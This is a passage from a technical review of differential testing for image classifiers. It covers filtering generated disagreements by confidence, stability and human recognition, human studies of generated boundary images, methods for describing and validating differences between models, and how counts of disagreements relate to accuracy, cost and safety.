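The simplest way to exclude near-ties is to require both classifiers to be confident. Wang and colleagues kept a photograph only if each classifier gave its own label a probability of at least 0.8. They reasoned that an error made with low confidence probably lies near the decision boundary and is less useful for improving the classifier.

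Golan and colleagues set a similar requirement for a pair of classifiers A and B with target classes y_a and y_b. They scored an image by

$$\min\{p_A(y_a),\; 1-p_A(y_b),\; p_B(y_b),\; 1-p_B(y_a)\}$$

and accepted it if the score was at least 0.75. They needed four terms because their networks rated each digit separately and could give a high probability to both a 3 and a 7. In an ordinary classifier the probabilities add up to 1, so 1 − p_A(y_b) can never be smaller than p_A(y_a). The score then reduces to the smaller of the two target probabilities, which Reznik and colleagues used to rank their images.

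Adversarial examples show that a classifier can be confident in a label and still change it after a tiny change to the image. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) measured how well a low top probability identifies ambiguous images and adversarial examples. Their score is the chance that a random image of the kind being tested gets a lower top probability than a random ordinary image, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score was 0.96 on MNIST and 0.91 on FashionMNIST for ambiguous images, but only 0.79 and 0.61 for adversarial examples. The classifiers had been trained partly on ambiguous images, which probably raised the scores for those images. A confidence threshold will therefore remove many near-ties but may keep many fragile disagreements.

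To detect fragile disagreements, a tester can disturb the latent vector directly. There is no established measure for two classifiers, but a simple one is

$$S(z) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[F(G(z+\sigma\epsilon_k)) = F(G(z)) \ \text{and}\ F'(G(z+\sigma\epsilon_k)) = F'(G(z))\big].$$

G is the generator, F and F′ return the two classifiers' labels, and each ε_k is a vector of standard normal numbers. The bracket equals 1 if both classifiers keep their labels and 0 otherwise, so S is the share of M slightly altered images on which the original disagreement persists. In a 400-dimensional latent space, setting σ to 0.05 moves the latent vector by about 1 unit, and the vector's typical length is 20.

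The same σ can be too small for one image and too large for another because, as Weiss and colleagues point out, the image changes much faster in some parts of the latent space than in others. They use the decoder's gradient to estimate how fast the image changes at a given point. A tester could use a smaller σ where the image changes quickly, so that the disturbance has about the same visible size for every disagreement.

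LATTE's generator rounds each part of the latent vector to the nearest of its learned codes. A small disturbance may round back to the same codes and produce exactly the same image. S would then be 1 even for a very fragile disagreement, so the tester should first check that the images have changed.

### A visible property

A tester can check an explanation such as Kang and colleagues' grey background on a single image by changing only the background. If the classifiers then agree, but still disagree after a comparable change elsewhere in the image, the background is a plausible explanation. The tester needs a larger collection of images to find out whether the same property explains other disagreements.

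A seed makes it easier to find candidate properties. If both classifiers gave the seed the same label, the cause of the disagreement must be among the changes the search made, and the fewer the changes, the fewer the possible explanations. Duan and colleagues measure how far an image has moved from its seed by what they call semantic drift:

$$d(x_{\text{seed}}, x_{\text{new}}) = 1 - \frac{\phi(x_{\text{seed}}) \cdot \phi(x_{\text{new}})}{\|\phi(x_{\text{seed}})\|\,\|\phi(x_{\text{new}})\|}.$$

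Here φ(x) is the vector that DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images, produces for the image x. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Drift is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

The table gives the average drift in tests of a single classifier.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATTE | 0.112 | 0.103 | 0.066 |
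| SINVAD | 0.135 | 0.124 | 0.093 |
| Mimicry | 0.159 | 0.142 | 0.114 |

LATTE's images were closest to their seeds on average, but the distance varied a lot from image to image. On MNIST, its standard deviation was above 0.05 for all three methods, more than twice the difference between LATTE's and SINVAD's averages.

Duan and colleagues compared drift across methods only in single-classifier tests, because a disagreement between two classifiers involves one image and does not depend on its seed. For pairs of classifiers, they tracked only how LATTE's drift grew as it moved further towards the anchors.

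Drift is useful for tracing the cause of a disagreement, but it does not show whether the disagreement is semantic. People may label an image differently from its seed even when drift is low. For example, removing a short stroke can turn a 7 into a 1 while leaving most of the image unchanged. High drift is no reason to discard an image that people can read clearly.

### The SINVAD human study

Kang and colleagues tested whether SINVAD's latent space matches human perception, with about 300 participants each for MNIST digits and EMNIST letters. For each dataset, they used SINVAD to move 100 real seed images to a classifier's decision boundary. They then used the adversarial attacks FGSM and C&W to move each seed to the boundary between the same two classes. This gave 400 images per dataset, including the seeds.

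Each participant rated 33 images: ten from each of the three methods and three real ones. For every image the participant rated from 1 to 5 how much it resembled the seed's class (the source) and how much it resembled the class on the other side of the boundary (the target). From these ratings Kang and colleagues calculated

$$\text{confusion score} = 5 - |\text{target} - \text{source}|.$$

A participant who rates an image 5 for "7" and 1 for "9" has no doubt that it is a 7, so the ambiguity score is 1. Ratings of 3 and 3 give the highest score, 5. Each generated image received about 30 pairs of ratings, and each real image about ten.

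Among the four images from the same seed, SINVAD's was the most confusing in 55 percent of cases on MNIST and 58 percent on EMNIST, where chance would give 25 percent. FGSM came second in average confusion. The difference between the two was statistically significant but small to medium. A random SINVAD score would be higher than a random FGSM score about 63 percent of the time on MNIST and 65 percent on EMNIST, counting ties as half. SINVAD's images also leaned less towards the seed's class.

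Static could also get a high confusion score, because people would rate it low for both classes. Kang and colleagues guard against this by using the sum of the two ratings, which they call acceptability and which would be low for static. They also recorded how long people took to answer.

| Measure | Real images | C&W | FGSM | SINVAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability, MNIST | 6.24 | 6.24 | 6.15 | 6.12 |
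| Acceptability, EMNIST | 6.44 | 6.49 | 6.38 | 6.55 |
| Seconds per image, MNIST | 6.13 | 6.69 | 6.90 | 7.20 |
| Seconds per image, EMNIST | 6.64 | 6.93 | 7.19 | 7.35 |

The acceptability of SINVAD's images did not differ significantly from that of real images on either dataset. The extra time people spent on SINVAD's images supports the confusion scores only weakly, because the difference from FGSM was tiny and, on EMNIST, not statistically significant.

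Kang and colleagues conclude that the latent space is close to human perception. A search through pixels can move an image to a classifier's decision boundary with changes that mean nothing to people. They argue that a search limited to realistic images can reach the boundary only by making an image that actually lies between two classes. This argument assumes that the classifier works well on realistic images.

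The result fits their conclusion but does not establish it. FGSM and C&W are designed to alter an image as little as possible, so the images they produce would look like the seed even if SINVAD's latent space were mediocre. An image can also confuse people without being realistic. For example, a half-strength 7 printed over a half-strength 9 might well get ratings of 3 and 3.

The confusion score measures how unsure each person is, while the recognition test concerns whether people agree. Suppose half the participants are sure that an image is a 7 and the other half are sure that it is a 9. Each participant's score is 1, the same as for a perfect 7. To detect the split, a tester has to compare the participants' preferred labels.

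SINVAD made these images by searching against one classifier, so the study doesn't show how people would interpret images found by searching for disagreements between two classifiers.

### When confusing images are useful

Human confusion counts in SINVAD's favour in that study, but it makes an image fail the recognition test. Testers use boundary testing to find where a single classifier switches labels, and a good classifier should switch where people are unsure. To compare two classifiers, testers need a correct label so that they can tell which one is wrong.

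Weiss and colleagues connect the two purposes. They call an image truly ambiguous if more than one class has a nonzero probability of being correct, regardless of what a classifier returns. A well-trained classifier's decision boundary should run through these ambiguous images. If it runs outside them, the classifier mislabels the images between the boundary and the ambiguous ones, even though people can classify them easily.

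Suppose a series of 100 images gradually turns a 4 into a 9. People agree on "4" up to image 40 and on "9" from image 61, and are unsure about the 20 images in between. Classifier A switches to "9" after image 45, B after image 55 and C after image 75. A and B disagree on ten images, all of them ambiguous, so neither is wrong. A and C disagree on 30 images. Half of these are ambiguous, but the other half, images 61 to 75, are clear 9s that C mislabels as "4".

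A boundary test of A would find an image near number 45, and people's confusion about it would confirm that A's boundary is in a reasonable place. A boundary test of C would find an image near number 75, which people clearly see as a 9, and this would expose C's error. Kang and colleagues' argument is harder to apply in C's case, because when a boundary image doesn't confuse people, either the search space or the classifier is poor, and the ratings alone cannot show which.

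A classifier's uncertainty is a poor substitute for asking people whether an image is ambiguous. Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 MNIST test images about which a classifier was least certain and judged only 18 to be possibly ambiguous. The others included invalid images and clear digits that were hard for the classifier to label.

A classifier can still be wrong about an ambiguous image. If people hesitate only between 3 and 8, for example, "5" is a wrong answer. Weiss and colleagues generated digits meant to be ambiguous between two particular classes and tested four kinds of network on them. After ordinary training, the networks' two most likely classes were the intended pair for only 32 percent of the images, compared with 95 percent when the training set included ambiguous digits. This suggests that ordinary classifiers often give an ambiguous image a label that fits neither reading.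 However, some of the images may be less ambiguous than intended, because the researchers inspected 300 of the digits themselves but did not run a full study with other people.

An ambiguous image can also show which classifier's probabilities are closer to human judgement. If people rate 4 and 9 as equally likely, a classifier that gives each about 0.5 matches them better than one that gives "4" 0.99. Golan and colleagues made this comparison by correlating each network's ratings with people's over all images and digits. They also count an image as evidence against both networks if both confidently detect a digit where people see none. Reznik and colleagues consider such images a less direct test of whether classifiers separate categories as people do, because classifiers learn to tell objects from each other, not necessarily from meaningless patterns.

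The recognition test is therefore right for deciding which classifier gave the wrong label. A tester who wants to examine boundaries or probabilities should keep the ambiguous images in a separate collection.

### Four invented images

Suppose classifiers F and G both choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and a search has produced the four images in the next table. To pass, an image must get the same label from at least nine of ten people and have a label distance of at least 0.01. Both classifiers must also have a confidence of at least 0.8 and keep their labels on at least 90 of 100 slightly altered copies. The confidence threshold comes from a published study by Wang and colleagues, and the other thresholds are for illustration.

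| Image | People's labels | F's label | G's label | Label distance | Copies on which both labels survive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey shapes | 2 "church", 3 "fountain", 5 "neither" | Church, 0.94 | Fountain, 0.92 | 0.0859 | 95 | Fails recognition |
| Duck on a pond | 10 "drake" | Drake, 0.95 | American coot, 0.90 | 0.0037 | 96 | Fails label distance |
| Church at dusk | 10 "church" | Church, 0.51 | Fountain, 0.50 | 0.0859 | 41 | Fails stability |
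| Church on a wet square | 10 "church" | Church, 0.96 | Fountain, 0.91 | 0.0859 | 97 | Passes all four if the water explains it |

When the tester removes the water from the picture of the church on the wet square, G changes its label to "church". If the tester changes an equally large patch of sky instead, the classifiers still disagree. The water therefore explains the disagreement, so the disagreement is semantic. The tester would learn little from the same check on the church at dusk, because almost any small change to that image could make the classifiers agree.

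The other three images may still be useful. G is wrong about the duck, which matters to someone who counts bird species but hardly matters to someone who only needs to know whether a bird is present. The grey shapes show that both classifiers can be confident about a meaningless picture. The church at dusk is clearly a church, but both classifiers are almost undecided about it, so a boundary test would count it against both.

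A tester with thousands of disagreements can have a computer filter them by confidence, stability and label distance, then show people only those that remain. Of the four images, only the grey shapes and the church on the wet square would remain, and the tester would need to edit only the one people recognised.

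## From single images to a described difference between models

If removing the water from one picture of a church makes the classifiers agree, the tester has explained their disagreement on that picture. A broader claim, such as "network A fails on grey backgrounds", covers every image with a grey background, including those nobody has looked at. To support it, the tester has to sort the inputs that trigger disagreements into groups, propose a property that a group shares, change only that property, and check the result on real photographs. Most published studies have carried out only one or two of these steps.

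### The grey background in SVHN

The grey background comes from Kang and colleagues' small trial on house numbers, where it appeared in one of the few triggering inputs they printed.

Even many such images would not have been enough to support the claim. Suppose 300 of 500 triggering inputs had grey backgrounds. If 60 percent of the images on which the networks agreed also had grey backgrounds, the background would have no connection with the disagreements. This could easily happen, because many house numbers are probably on grey walls.

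Kang and colleagues' score favours images on which only N has changed its label. A tester who noticed grey backgrounds in these images would therefore blame N, even if N′ had just as much trouble with them. Repeating the search with the networks swapped would help show whether the problem affects one network or both. This matters if several networks are combined into a more accurate ensemble, as Kang and colleagues suggest, because the ensemble has to rely on the right network for each kind of image.

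### What DiG-IN found

Augustin and colleagues got further with DiG-IN, which searches Stable Diffusion's inputs for images that one classifier assigns to a chosen class and another does not. Earlier researchers had reported that adversarially trained classifiers rely more on an object's shape and less on its texture. One of the DiG-IN comparisons examined this difference using two versions of ViT-S, a small vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches). Only the robust version had undergone adversarial training.

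The standard and robust networks both usually labelled Stable Diffusion's original pictures correctly and with high confidence. The search then altered the pictures to raise the robust network's probability for the class and lower the standard network's. The objects kept their shapes, but their surfaces became smooth and cartoon-like, and the standard network's probability fell to zero. When Augustin and colleagues reversed the search, the images gained texture and the shapes changed considerably. Both results fit the known difference between the networks, which is a useful check on the method.

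Augustin and colleagues' new findings concern CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text. CLIP learned from captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. It can therefore classify an image without training on labelled examples, by choosing the class whose name has the vector closest to the image's, which is called zero-shot classification. They compared a zero-shot CLIP model with ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, and found four kinds of image that CLIP confidently assigned to a class and ConvNeXt did not.

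To check that these errors were not limited to generated images, they searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images, for similar images using descriptions such as "an image of a spoon on a wooden table". They show a real image that triggers the same error for each of the four classes, but the wider search gave stronger evidence for some errors than for others.

| CLIP's label | What the generated image shows | What the search of LAION-5B returned |
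|---|---|---|
| Steel arch bridge | A stone arch bridge | Many images with the same error |
| Wooden spoon | A spoon on a wooden table | Many images with the same error |
| Waffle iron | Waffles | Some waffles that ConvNeXt also labelled "waffle iron" with high confidence |
| Space bar | The words "space bar" in front of a picture of space | Only a few images that fit the description |

CLIP apparently responds to parts of the class name even when the object is missing. These errors also occur on real images, not just those generated by Stable Diffusion, but the real images don't show how often. The retrieval tool used a CLIP model to find images close to the description, so they are not a random sample of spoons or bridges.

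ImageNet has a class for stone arch bridges, "viaduct", and CLIP labelled seven of its 50 validation photographs (14 percent) "steel arch bridge". With so few photographs, the error rate for similar ones could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 26 percent.

To find what would correct the error, Augustin and colleagues edited misclassified photographs until CLIP labelled them "viaduct", with a penalty on changes to the background. From the edits, they concluded that CLIP separates the two classes by the shape of the arch and mistakes narrow stone bridges for steel ones. The class names suggest instead that CLIP ignores the difference between stone and steel, so the obvious description of a group of errors can be wrong. The explanation based on arch shape is also tentative, because the edits could change several things about a bridge at once.

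They also replaced ConvNeXt-B with a ViT-B classifier and obtained the same CLIP errors. This suggests that the errors come from CLIP itself and not from the choice of comparison network.

### Inside or outside the true class

To turn such images into a claim, a tester also has to know whether they show the chosen class. Augustin and colleagues distinguish images inside the true class from images outside it. The standard ViT-S wrongly rejects a smooth, cartoon-like version of an object that is still inside its class, so the tester can claim that this network misses smooth objects. CLIP wrongly accepts a metal spoon on a wooden table, which is outside the class "wooden spoon", so the tester can claim that CLIP applies the class too broadly. A developer might correct the ViT-S by training it on smoother examples of each class, and CLIP by giving it more precise class names.

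When one classifier wrongly accepts an image, the other may also be wrong. The images of empty wine glasses that ConvNeXt-B labeled "goblet" and ViT-B labeled "red wine" contain no object from ImageNet's classes. They still show a difference between the networks, but they give no reason to prefer either one.

The comparison of ViT-B with ConvNeXt-B also produced differences that are harder to describe. For "tabby cat", only the ViT recognised a close-up of a face with large green eyes, and only ConvNeXt gave a high probability to a more distant view without visible eyes. Because the two pictures differ in both distance and eyes, it is unclear which matters. For "shower curtain", ConvNeXt recognised colourful curtains and the ViT recognised grey ones. Colour is a plausible explanation, but a few printed images are not enough to rule out others, such as the pattern on the fabric.

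### Grouping the images

With hundreds of triggering inputs, a tester needs a way to sort them. *TOPOMAP* (De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella, 2026) groups test images by their features without using the classifier under test. It compresses each image to a shorter list of numbers (86 instead of 784 for MNIST) and clusters the lists. It tries several combinations of compression and clustering methods, and for each one it trains a separate neural network to recognise which cluster an image belongs to. It then finds the pair of clusters that each network confuses most easily, and keeps the combination for which that pair is best separated.

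This produced 90 clusters for MNIST and 40 for CIFAR-10. One MNIST cluster contained thin, slanted 5s, and others contained thick 5s that were either wide or compact. The CIFAR-10 clusters separated horses on dark, white and open-air backgrounds. A tester would need a cluster based on background, like these, to notice a problem with grey backgrounds.

People could not always see what the images in a cluster had in common. De Vita and colleagues showed participants examples from two clusters and asked them to sort new images between the two. On MNIST, people and the network tended to be accurate on the same pairs of clusters, with a correlation of 0.74 between their accuracies. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.35 and not statistically significant. A network may therefore be able to recognise a cluster of photographs even when the tester cannot name a property they share.

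De Vita and colleagues tested the clusters on 388 deliberately faulty networks, each trained with a mistake such as wrong labels or an unsuitable learning rate. They compared each with the original network on six datasets of images, speech and text. When the full test set could expose a fault, the most revealing clusters exposed it with about 9 percent of the test inputs on average. Random samples of the same size exposed these faults 65 percent of the time.

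The clusters succeeded every time, but this was guaranteed because the researchers chose them using the same test inputs and kept adding clusters until the fault showed. A fairer comparison would be to choose the clusters on one half of the inputs and measure their success on the other. De Vita and colleagues also suggest using the clusters to compare a network before and after retraining, but they did not compare two rival classifiers.

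A tester who uses clusters to compare classifiers should include the images on which the classifiers agree. If the classifiers disagree on 10 percent of all generated images but on 45 percent of those in one cluster, that cluster is worth examining. Clustering only the images that trigger disagreement would show what kinds of image the search produces, but not which kinds are especially likely to cause disagreement.

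### Putting the difference into words

A program can also suggest what distinguishes one set of images from another. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents one called VisDiff. It draws 20 images from each set, writes a caption for each image, and asks a language model what is more often true of the first set than of the second. It repeats this with other samples, then scores every proposed description on all the images.

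VisDiff scores a description by using CLIP to measure how closely each image matches it. The score is the chance that a random image from the first set matches better than a random image from the second, so 0.5 means the description does not separate the sets. On the hardest 50 of 187 pairs of image sets with a known difference, VisDiff's top-ranked description received 61 percent for correctness, with half marks for partial matches, and the best of its top five received 80 percent.

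Dunlap and colleagues used VisDiff to compare zero-shot CLIP with a ResNet trained on labelled images, and found that CLIP was better at recognising text within images. That ability can also cause errors, and reading the words in DiG-IN's "space bar" image probably contributed to CLIP's wrong answer.

*Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (2025) uses a similar comparison for two image generators. It gives a language model two groups of prompts, those for which the generators' images differ in a particular way and those for which they do not, and asks which concepts appear mainly in the first group. A tester comparing classifiers could do the same with triggering inputs and images from the same search on which the classifiers agree.

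The descriptions are still only proposals. VisDiff discards those that fail a statistical test at the 5 percent level, but about one in twenty meaningless descriptions will pass by chance. CLIP's errors can also affect the scores. If CLIP matches a metal spoon on a wooden table to "wooden spoon", VisDiff may report that a set contains wooden spoons when it mostly contains wooden tables.

### Changing one property at a time

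The next step is to change the proposed property and leave everything else alone. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, do this with StyleGAN. Each of its layers has many numerical controls, called channels, and a single channel may affect only the eyebrows or the lighting. Their program, Detect, tests one classifier as follows:

1. Generate an image and estimate which channels have the greatest influence on the classifier's score for the class.
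2. Change one of these channels at a time, in the direction that should lower the score.
3. Keep each change that lowers the score by more than 40 percent.
4. Show a vision-language model the original image, the altered image and a map of the difference, and ask whether the property that matters for the task has changed.

If the task is to detect glasses, the score should fall when a change removes them. If the score falls sharply when only the eyebrows change, the classifier is relying on an irrelevant feature, which Chen and colleagues call spurious. They tested two classifiers this way, starting from 88 random seeds for each. One was a ResNet50 trained in full on photographs of faces, and the other was a vision transformer called SWAG, in which only the last layers were trained for the task.

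| | ResNet50 | SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at detecting glasses | 99.70% | 99.17% |
| Altered images with a large fall in score | 548 | 524 |
| Of these, images whose channel had this effect more than once | 415 | 168 |
| Of those, images with a relevant change | 329 (79%) | 55 (33%) |
| Share of channels that were relevant | 0.65 | 0.41 |

The spurious features also differed. ResNet50's included eyebrow height, clothing and the style of the frames, while SWAG's were more general, such as face width, lighting and exposure. A developer could name and investigate these differences, which are not visible in the two accuracies.

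However, the percentages for SWAG describe only a third of its altered images, because Chen and colleagues left out every channel that had a large effect only once. The counts of relevant and spurious channels also add up to more than the number of channels they kept (95 versus 60 for SWAG), so at least 35 of SWAG's channels must count as both. Such a channel probably changed the glasses on some faces and something else on others. StyleGAN's channels separate properties better than the intermediate vectors that Mimicry mixes, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the separation is imperfect.

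They also tested each classifier separately, so their results show two lists of weaknesses, not the causes of particular disagreements. To find those, a tester could make the same change to the same image and compare its effects on both classifiers:

$$\big[p_A(y \mid x') - p_A(y \mid x)\big] - \big[p_B(y \mid x') - p_B(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and y is the correct class, which the change must not alter. A strongly negative result means that the change hurts A much more than B. The tester should try removing a suspected property, as with the water in front of the church, and also adding it. If grey backgrounds are the problem, making the background grey should create disagreements on images where the classifiers had agreed.

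### Patterns in selected examples

People easily see patterns in a dozen pictures, especially if the pictures were selected. The search picks each triggering input from thousands of candidates, and a researcher may then print the ones that are easiest to explain. A property that the pictures share may come from the search objective, the generator or the researcher's choice rather than from the difference between the classifiers.

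The results also depend on which models the search targets. Reznik and colleagues searched for images against four adversarially trained classifiers, then ran other adversarially trained classifiers on those images. Classifiers that had not guided the search for an image agreed with people more often than those that had, so the images partly reflect weaknesses specific to the targeted models. A tester who wants to make a claim about a whole type of network should check it on networks of that type that were not used in the search.

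### A held-out test

A tester can guard against false patterns by using one set of images to propose a property and another to test it. Before looking at any results, the tester sets aside half of the seeds and every image the search makes from them. Dividing the images at random is riskier because versions of the same seed could end up in both halves. Chen and colleagues divided their generated images at random when they retrained the ResNet50, and its accuracy on the held-out images rose from 93.5 to 100 percent. If the training half also contained versions of the same faces, some of that gain may not carry over to new faces.

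The tester can use the other half to group images, try descriptions and make edits. The tester then writes down one claim and a rule for recognising the property, for example that a background counts as grey if more than half of it is grey. Someone who cannot see the classifiers' labels applies the rule to the held-out images. If grey backgrounds are more common among the disagreements than among the agreements, the pattern was probably not an accident of the images the tester explored.

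The held-out images still come from the same generator and objective, so the claim also needs real photographs, chosen without looking at the classifiers' labels. SVHN has 26,032 test images, and the tester could use those that did not serve as seeds. For two networks A and B with error rates e, the quantity to measure is

$$\Delta = \big(e_A^{\text{grey}} - e_B^{\text{grey}}\big) - \big(e_A^{\text{other}} - e_B^{\text{other}}\big).$$

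The second bracket is necessary because A may simply be worse than B on all images. Suppose the tester checks 400 photographs of each kind, with these invented results:

| | Grey background | Other background |
|---|---|---|
| Only A is wrong | 26 | 9 |
| Only B is wrong | 8 | 7 |

A's error rate is 4.5 percentage points higher than B's on grey backgrounds and 0.5 points higher on others, so Δ is 4 points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 7.4 points. If the tester chose the claim in advance, this is modest evidence for it. But if the tester had tried 20 unrelated properties on these photographs and reported the one with the strongest result, chance alone would produce a result at least this strong more than a third of the time.

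Even a clear result on photographs would not show that the grey background causes the errors, because photographs with grey backgrounds may also be darker or blurrier. Editing only the background helps to test this. If A does worse on grey-background photographs but the edits have no effect, the cause is probably something that tends to accompany grey backgrounds. If the edits make A fail but A does no worse on grey-background photographs, the edits may have introduced a flaw that real images lack.

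## What disagreements can and cannot say about which model is safer

Suppose a tester has shown that classifier A does worse than classifier B on grey backgrounds. Whether A is the worse choice overall depends on how often grey backgrounds occur in use, and on what A's errors there cost. The link between disagreements and accuracy is an identity:

$$\text{error}(A) - \text{error}(B) = P(A \text{ wrong}, B \text{ right}) - P(A \text{ right}, B \text{ wrong}).$$

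Each classifier's error rate is the share of images that only it gets wrong plus the share that both get wrong. The second share is the same for A and B, so it cancels out of the difference between their error rates. Images on which the classifiers agree therefore don't affect that difference, and a tester needs correct labels only for the disagreements to find out which classifier is more accurate.

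The same two terms describe an update from an old network to a new one. In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a negative flip is an image that the old network labels correctly and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. An update that fixes 300 errors in 10,000 images and introduces 200 raises accuracy by one percentage point, but users will see 200 failures they did not have before.

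### What a count leaves out

The probabilities in the identity refer to the operating distribution, which a search does not sample from, so counts from a search can favor the less accurate classifier. Suppose a search returns 1,000 valid disagreements, with A alone wrong on 700 and B alone wrong on 300. If the images only A gets wrong make up 0.1 percent of the images the classifiers receive in use, and the images only B gets wrong make up 5 percent, then A is more accurate by 4.9 percentage points, even though B made fewer of the errors found by the search.

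The severity of errors can reverse the order again. If each of A's errors does 100 units of harm and each of B's does 1, the expected harm per image is 0.001 × 100 = 0.10 for A and 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for B, so B is safer. The two models are equally safe when an error by A does 50 times as much harm as an error by B. B also did better in the original count of 700 to 300, but this is a coincidence, because that count doesn't include how often the errors occur or how much harm they do. If all errors were equally harmful, the same 1,000 images would be compatible with A being much safer.

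In general, let c(y, k) be the cost of giving label k to an image whose correct label is y. The difference in expected cost is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(y, A(x)) - c(y, B(x))\big],$$

where A(x) and B(x) are the two labels. The bracket is zero whenever the labels agree, so disagreements still settle the comparison. But images on which both classifiers are wrong in different ways now count too. If A labels a stop sign "speed limit" and B labels it "give way", the two errors cancel in the comparison of accuracy and probably not in the comparison of costs.

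Some errors may be so serious that a developer will not accept them at any frequency. If a search finds one valid image that causes such an error, that can be enough to reject the classifier. But finding no such image for classifier B doesn't show that B never makes the error, because the search may have missed one or the generator may be unable to make one.

For any other decision, the tester has to estimate the frequencies from images collected in use. In the invented case, 2,000 such images would contain about two that only A gets wrong. That is too few to tell which model is safer, because the 95 percent confidence interval for A's cost would run from about 0.01 to 0.36, which includes B's cost of 0.05. With 20,000 images, the tester would expect about 20 and an interval from 0.06 to 0.15, which is just enough to conclude that B is safer. Someone would have to label only the 1,000 or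 so images on which the models disagree.

### The same pair under two searches

Figures from Aghababaeyan and colleagues show how much the split depends on the search. For each of their four pairs of MNIST classifiers, they took 1,000 valid, labelled disagreements from DiffGAN and 1,000 from DRfuzz, and counted how often only the first classifier (A) was right and how often only the second (B) was. On the remaining images both were wrong.

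| Pair | Errors on 10,000 test images (A, B) | DiffGAN: only A right, only B right | DRfuzz: only A right, only B right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 | 74, 50 | 121, 742 | 282, 480 |
| MNIST 2 | 91, 45 | 285, 620 | 294, 586 |
| MNIST 3 | 296, 107 | 198, 687 | 267, 560 |
| MNIST 4 | 115, 67 | 298, 592 | 303, 569 |

In every pair, both programs favour B, which is also the more accurate classifier on the test set. This is some evidence that when one classifier is clearly better, a search usually identifies the better one. But the size of the lead is not a reliable measure of how much better B is, since DiffGAN gives B its largest lead in the first pair, where the test accuracies are closest.

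The test set allows a rough check of DiffGAN's and DRfuzz's counts. In the first pair, A made 24 more errors than B, and the two disagreed on 82 images. If one of them was right every time they disagreed, B alone was right on 53 images and A alone on 29. If instead as many of the disagreements as possible were on images both models got wrong, the numbers are 32 and 8. So B alone was right between 1.8 and 4 times as often as A alone. The ratio is 6.1 for DiffGAN and 1.7 for DRfuzz. In the third pair, the same calculation gives a ratio of at least 5.8 on the test set, compared with 3.5 for DiffGAN and 2.1 for DRfuzz. DiffGAN therefore overstated B's lead in one pair and understated it in another, so no fixed correction would make its counts accurate.

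### Disagreements drawn from use

Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023), a team at the medical device company Medtronic, avoided this problem by finding disagreements on real patients' recordings. *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* compares an old and a new network that check heart recordings for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. The team ran both on 4,302 recordings from 771 patients. The networks disagreed on 307, and experts labelled only those, which cut the labelling by 93 percent.

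Musgrove and colleagues assessed sensitivity, the share of recordings with atrial fibrillation that a network flags, separately from specificity, the share of recordings without it that the network clears. A single accuracy figure would have hidden the difference between missed arrhythmias and false alarms, which have very different consequences. They took the old network's specificity of 72.7 percent from an earlier study and added the new network's net gain on the disagreements, as a share of all recordings without atrial fibrillation. This gave the new network a specificity of 87.5 percent. Its sensitivity was 99.1 percent.

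They then had experts label all 1,372 recordings from 331 other patients. The new network's specificity was 88.9 percent and its sensitivity 99.1 percent, both close to the estimates. The old network's specificity was 81.4 percent, compared with an estimate of 72.7. Specificity thus improved by 7.5 points on the second set, about half of the 14.8 points suggested by the first. The two sets of patients may have differed, or the assumed number of recordings without the condition may have been wrong. Either way, the close match for the new network could be partly luck. Disagreements give the difference between two networks, and turning that into an absolute figure requires outside assumptions.

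### Errors that both classifiers make

Differential testing misses errors that both models share, and these can be common. VGG16BN and ResNet34 have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues mention that the two networks gave the same wrong label to 3,149 of the 7,500 difficult photographs in ImageNet-A, or 42 percent.

Errors that both networks share do not affect which one is more accurate, but they matter a great deal to whether either is safe enough to use. They also limit the benefit of running both networks and calling in a person whenever they disagree, since shared errors would not trigger an alert.

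Images that both classifiers label the same way can even affect which one is safer, if the tester measures something other than accuracy or cost per error. For example, classifiers A and B might give identical labels to 1,000 images, with the same 20 wrong, in a system that refers the 100 least confident cases to a person who corrects any errors. If 18 of the errors are among A's 100 least confident images and only 5 are among B's, the system makes 2 errors with A and 15 with B, so A is much safer despite the identical labels.

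Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, measured how often this problem arises. The study compared classifiers by accuracy and by the share of images that a classifier both accepts and gets wrong, averaged over every possible confidence threshold. In 108 comparisons on nine datasets, labeling the images on which the classifiers disagreed was always enough to choose between them by accuracy, but never by the second measure. With pretrained image classifiers, choosing between confidence scores with certainty required labels for 68 to 91 percent of 10,000 images. Accepting a small loss reduced this to 50 to 67 percent.

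The F1 score, a common measure for detecting a rare class, has a similar weakness. It is twice the number of correctly detected positives, divided by the sum of the number of true positives in the data and the number the classifier reports. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ten items, four of them positive. Two classifiers disagree on three items, which the first labels positive and the second negative. Only one of the three is positive. Both classifiers label three of the remaining items positive and four negative. If the other three positive items are among those both label negative, the first classifier scores higher, with an F1 of 0.20 against 0. If they are the three both label positive, the second scores higher, with 0.86 against 0.80. Either way, the second classifier is correct on one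 more item in ten.

In tests on tabular, malware and network data, Fernández-Barrios and colleagues found that even after every disagreement was labelled, either classifier could still have been ahead by at least 0.01 in about a fifth of comparisons. The surprising ranking was possible in those comparisons, but not necessarily true. A tester should still choose the measure first, because it determines whether labelling disagreements will be enough.

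### Four robust classifiers and sixty people

The November 2026 study by Reznik and colleagues is the most thorough attempt to judge classifiers by images from a latent search. Many researchers hoped adversarial training would make classifiers categorise images more as people do, and there is evidence that it does to some extent. Reznik and colleagues asked whether this resemblance extends to the boundaries between categories.

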